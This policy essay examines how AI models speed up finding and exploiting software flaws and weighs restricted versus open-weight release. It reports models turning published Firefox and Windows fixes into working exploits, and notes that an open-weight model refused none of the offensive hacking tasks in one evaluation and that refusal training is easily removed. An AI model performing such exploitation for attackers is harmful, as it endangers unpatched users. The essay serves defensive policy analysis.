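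AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Google's agents found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Two consecutive Chrome versions released by July fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and better ways of directing them (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

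Checking a report used to take a Google employee from five minutes to more than half an hour. Google has automated much of this work and estimates that the automation saves hundreds of hours a month. Its agents also propose fixes for most flaws and write tests for them, which can save weeks, though a developer still reviews each fix. Google's post gives no figure for how often the proposed fixes are wrong.

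The next steps are harder to speed up. Chrome and Firefox are built from public code, so a fix is often visible before users receive it. During this interval, which security engineers call the patch gap, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in under an hour. The median fix took 19 days to reach users. The exploits worked against that part of Firefox alone, so attacking the whole browser would be harder.

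Mythos Preview also exploited 8 of 21 patched flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public, for about $2,000 each. For comparison, WannaCry arrived 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

Installing the fix is often the slowest step. Xiao and colleagues note that one Microsoft service for managed computers typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Google says it can release a fix for a Chrome flaw within one or two days of triage, but users may then put off restarting the browser. The company is working on updates that don't need a restart. Nobody has a similar remedy for factory controllers and medical devices, which may have to run without interruption or wait for a fix from the manufacturer.

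A single fix can take a lot of coordination, as a case from October shows. Researchers at the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs perhaps 70% of websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and internet companies to prepare protections before the announcement.

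The plan nearly worked, but *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that it broke down at release, when companies around the world rushed to install the patches. Many sites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) explains that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Secrecy gives everyone time to prepare, but Wiz's independent discovery shows that a defender can't assume nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime.

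### Reports are outrunning repairs

The best public figures on repairs come from Anthropic, which has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in free software that much of the internet relies on. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
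|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported six to seven flaws for every one that maintainers patched. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported.

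These figures probably make repair look slower than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they have had little time to deal with the latest reports. But the figures also count a flaw as fixed as soon as the maintainers release a patch, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow cases and will rise as maintainers complete them.

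The main constraint is the number of people available to check and fix what the models find. Six outside security firms check Claude's findings, and Anthropic says this review limits how many it can report. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked the company to send reports more slowly. OpenAI's programme for free software tries to help by sending engineers along with the findings. By June, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of problems and merged dozens of patches. They reviewed every finding by hand because the models raised many false alarms.

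This can be true even though, on Anthropic's dashboard, 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a correct finding can still waste a maintainer's time.

Companies fix their own code much faster because they don't have to contact a volunteer and agree on when to announce the flaw. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that OpenAI's similar product has automatically classified more than 500,000 findings as fixed. That total is hard to compare with the others because people may not have confirmed that each finding was a real flaw.

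Outsiders also have trouble checking the companies' claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected to Anthropic withholding details of the flaws and found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them. Anthropic's dashboard includes coded records of its findings, which outsiders can compare with the details once Anthropic publishes them. These records make it harder for Anthropic to invent a discovery afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge how serious the unpublished flaws are.

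Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Another defender may have found them first, and an attacker could have too.

### When does more searching favour defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) proposed the best-known theory of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result for cybersecurity: extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

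For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it independently. If each finds 10, they will have about one in common. The defender fixes that one, which leaves the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 left. But if each finds 90, the defender fixes about 81 of the attacker's 90, which again leaves nine.

This assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds in time. If each side finds a share *p* of the flaws, and the defender repairs a share *f* of those it finds before the attacker can use them, the attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p* × *f*) usable flaws. The table shows how much the repair rate affects this number.

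| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds repaired in time | 75% repaired in time | 25% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 31 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 75 |

When the repair rate is 50% or lower, more searching by both sides never reduces the attacker's total. Chrome's rate is probably above 50% for users who restart promptly. The rate for the free software in Anthropic's programme may well be below 50%, since 12% of reported flaws have been patched so far, but the dashboard doesn't show whether any attacker has found the same flaws.

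The arithmetic doesn't account for some flaws being more dangerous than others, for programmers adding new ones, or for the two sides' searches overlapping if they use similar models. The withdrawals in Berlin and the double discovery in PHP suggest that searchers often find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who search first, because each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found.

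*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies spend money on defence, because attackers gain if they invest and a company does nothing. This is a serious problem for small hospitals, local governments and anyone else with old equipment and few security staff. Mozilla is much better placed, since it writes its own software and can send updates straight to users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders can now "win, decisively", after years when they could at best make exploits expensive.

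A technical lead also protects defenders better in some fields than in others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A lead helps defenders more in software. If a strong model finds a flaw and everyone installs the fix, an attacker with a weaker model can't use that flaw later.

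*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's view that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and learning about them prompts programmers to fix them. AI makes flaws even harder to keep secret, since more people can now find them. But publishing code may help defenders less if AI lets attackers exploit a flaw before programmers fix it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update late.

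Researchers also use "balance" to mean different things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore considers it less useful to decide which side is ahead than to look for ways to help defenders. On the evidence above, more flaw-finding helps them under four conditions:

- Defenders search before attackers do, with models at least as good.
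- They repair well over half of what they find, and users install the repairs, before attackers can exploit the flaws.
- Programmers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. Google's automatic checks blocked more than 20 flaws from reaching Chrome users in May alone.
- Other protections limit the damage while a repair is pending.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders' head start depends on how long attackers take to get similar models. The strongest hacking models have all been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. Open-weight models have followed some months later.

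In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, looked closer to the leading models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on building exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which uses a combined measure of cyber ability, put the gap at six to seven months in October.

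OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by six to seven months, one would match its hacking ability around March or April 2027. This projection rests on one trend, and AISI's wider range for the lag would move the earliest date to January.

The projected date could easily be too early. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February 2026, before the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. To match Astra by the spring, an open-weight developer would have to reproduce that jump and then a second one. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models can keep up with such jumps. A company could also build such a model and decide not to publish it.

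The projection could also be too late, since the gap has narrowed before. And attackers don't need a model as good as Astra to benefit from what stronger models find. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Every published fix removes a flaw for people who install it, but also reveals that flaw to attackers, including those using open-weight models, while other people have yet to update. A defender who uses a closed model to fix 1,000 flaws therefore makes people who update promptly safer, but may expose those who update slowly to more attacks, at least for a while.

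### Safeguards that stay with the developer

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can block dangerous requests, investigate suspicious customers, close accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI relies on several of these measures for Astra.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off access. They can also copy the model and pass it on. The developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says users can often remove this training easily. Removing it may not even be necessary, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

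Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. An attacker who can accept a lower success rate could make many more attempts for the same money.

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or ministry can use one to search its own code for vulnerabilities without sending the code to another company. It can also adapt the model to its systems and keep using it even if the developer stops offering it. Safety researchers can examine how the model works. Once the model is public, these benefits and the risks are both permanent.

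As a compromise, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks, tested the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose most capable hacking models remain available only to registered organisations. Two weeks is enough time for a company to install an available update, but the PHP repair took two months.

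A threshold like OpenAI's Critical level can therefore delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. OpenAI can restrict Astra, but it can't control a comparable model from another company, and its own rules allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases such a model without them.

A company that plans to publish a model's parameters has to judge the risk before release, because it can't tighten the rules afterward as a closed developer can when it sees misuse. It should base its decision on what the model can do with its refusals removed. Companies may also apply different thresholds, so the most permissive developer able to build such a model largely determines when everyone gets its capabilities.

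### Does restricted access buy useful time?

Anthropic argued in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. It released the model only to about 50 partners, to allow time for repairs. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

Large software makers have used that time to find serious flaws. In the first month, most of Anthropic's partners each found hundreds, and together they found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its main systems, of which 400 were serious. If criminals had received the same model on the same day, these companies would have had to race them to find the flaws.

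But a delay only helps if someone fixes the flaws, and the growing backlog in free software suggests that many projects can't do so quickly enough. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, and says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

Tom Uren, who writes about security policy, thinks the argument over access is already out of date. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he agrees with the Five Eyes security agencies that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious people. This is convincing as a forecast, but it came too early to justify releasing everything. On Epoch AI's measure, attackers using open-weight models in October were still months behind, and defenders can repair a lot of software in six months.

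A stronger objection is that restrictions also hold back defenders. A small software maker or an independent researcher may need the best model as much as Cloudflare does but have more trouble getting it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

It is also hard to give defenders only the harmless part of this ability. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, searched more than 30 million lines of Linux kernel code and flagged hundreds of possible problems. It then built 24 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine. Such exploits help maintainers decide which reports to deal with first, but attackers would want them too.

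Wider access would help some defenders much more than others. A company with programmers could search its own products for flaws, and a security consultant could test more clients. A small hospital would gain little from using Astra directly if it had nobody to read the results and no right to alter the software in its equipment. It depends on manufacturers to fix their products and on its own staff to install the updates.

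The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the developer gives access to many defenders outside the largest companies and pays for people to help with repairs. OpenAI has moved in this direction with a programme that offers free-software projects engineers as well as models. It reported in June that more than 30 projects had agreed to take part, far fewer than the 680 to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November.

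Neither wide access nor a few months' delay solves the problem for equipment that nobody can patch quickly. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, detailed activity logs and a second proof of identity at login. Requiring that second proof would probably have stopped the criminals who entered Change Healthcare with a stolen password, whatever AI model they had.
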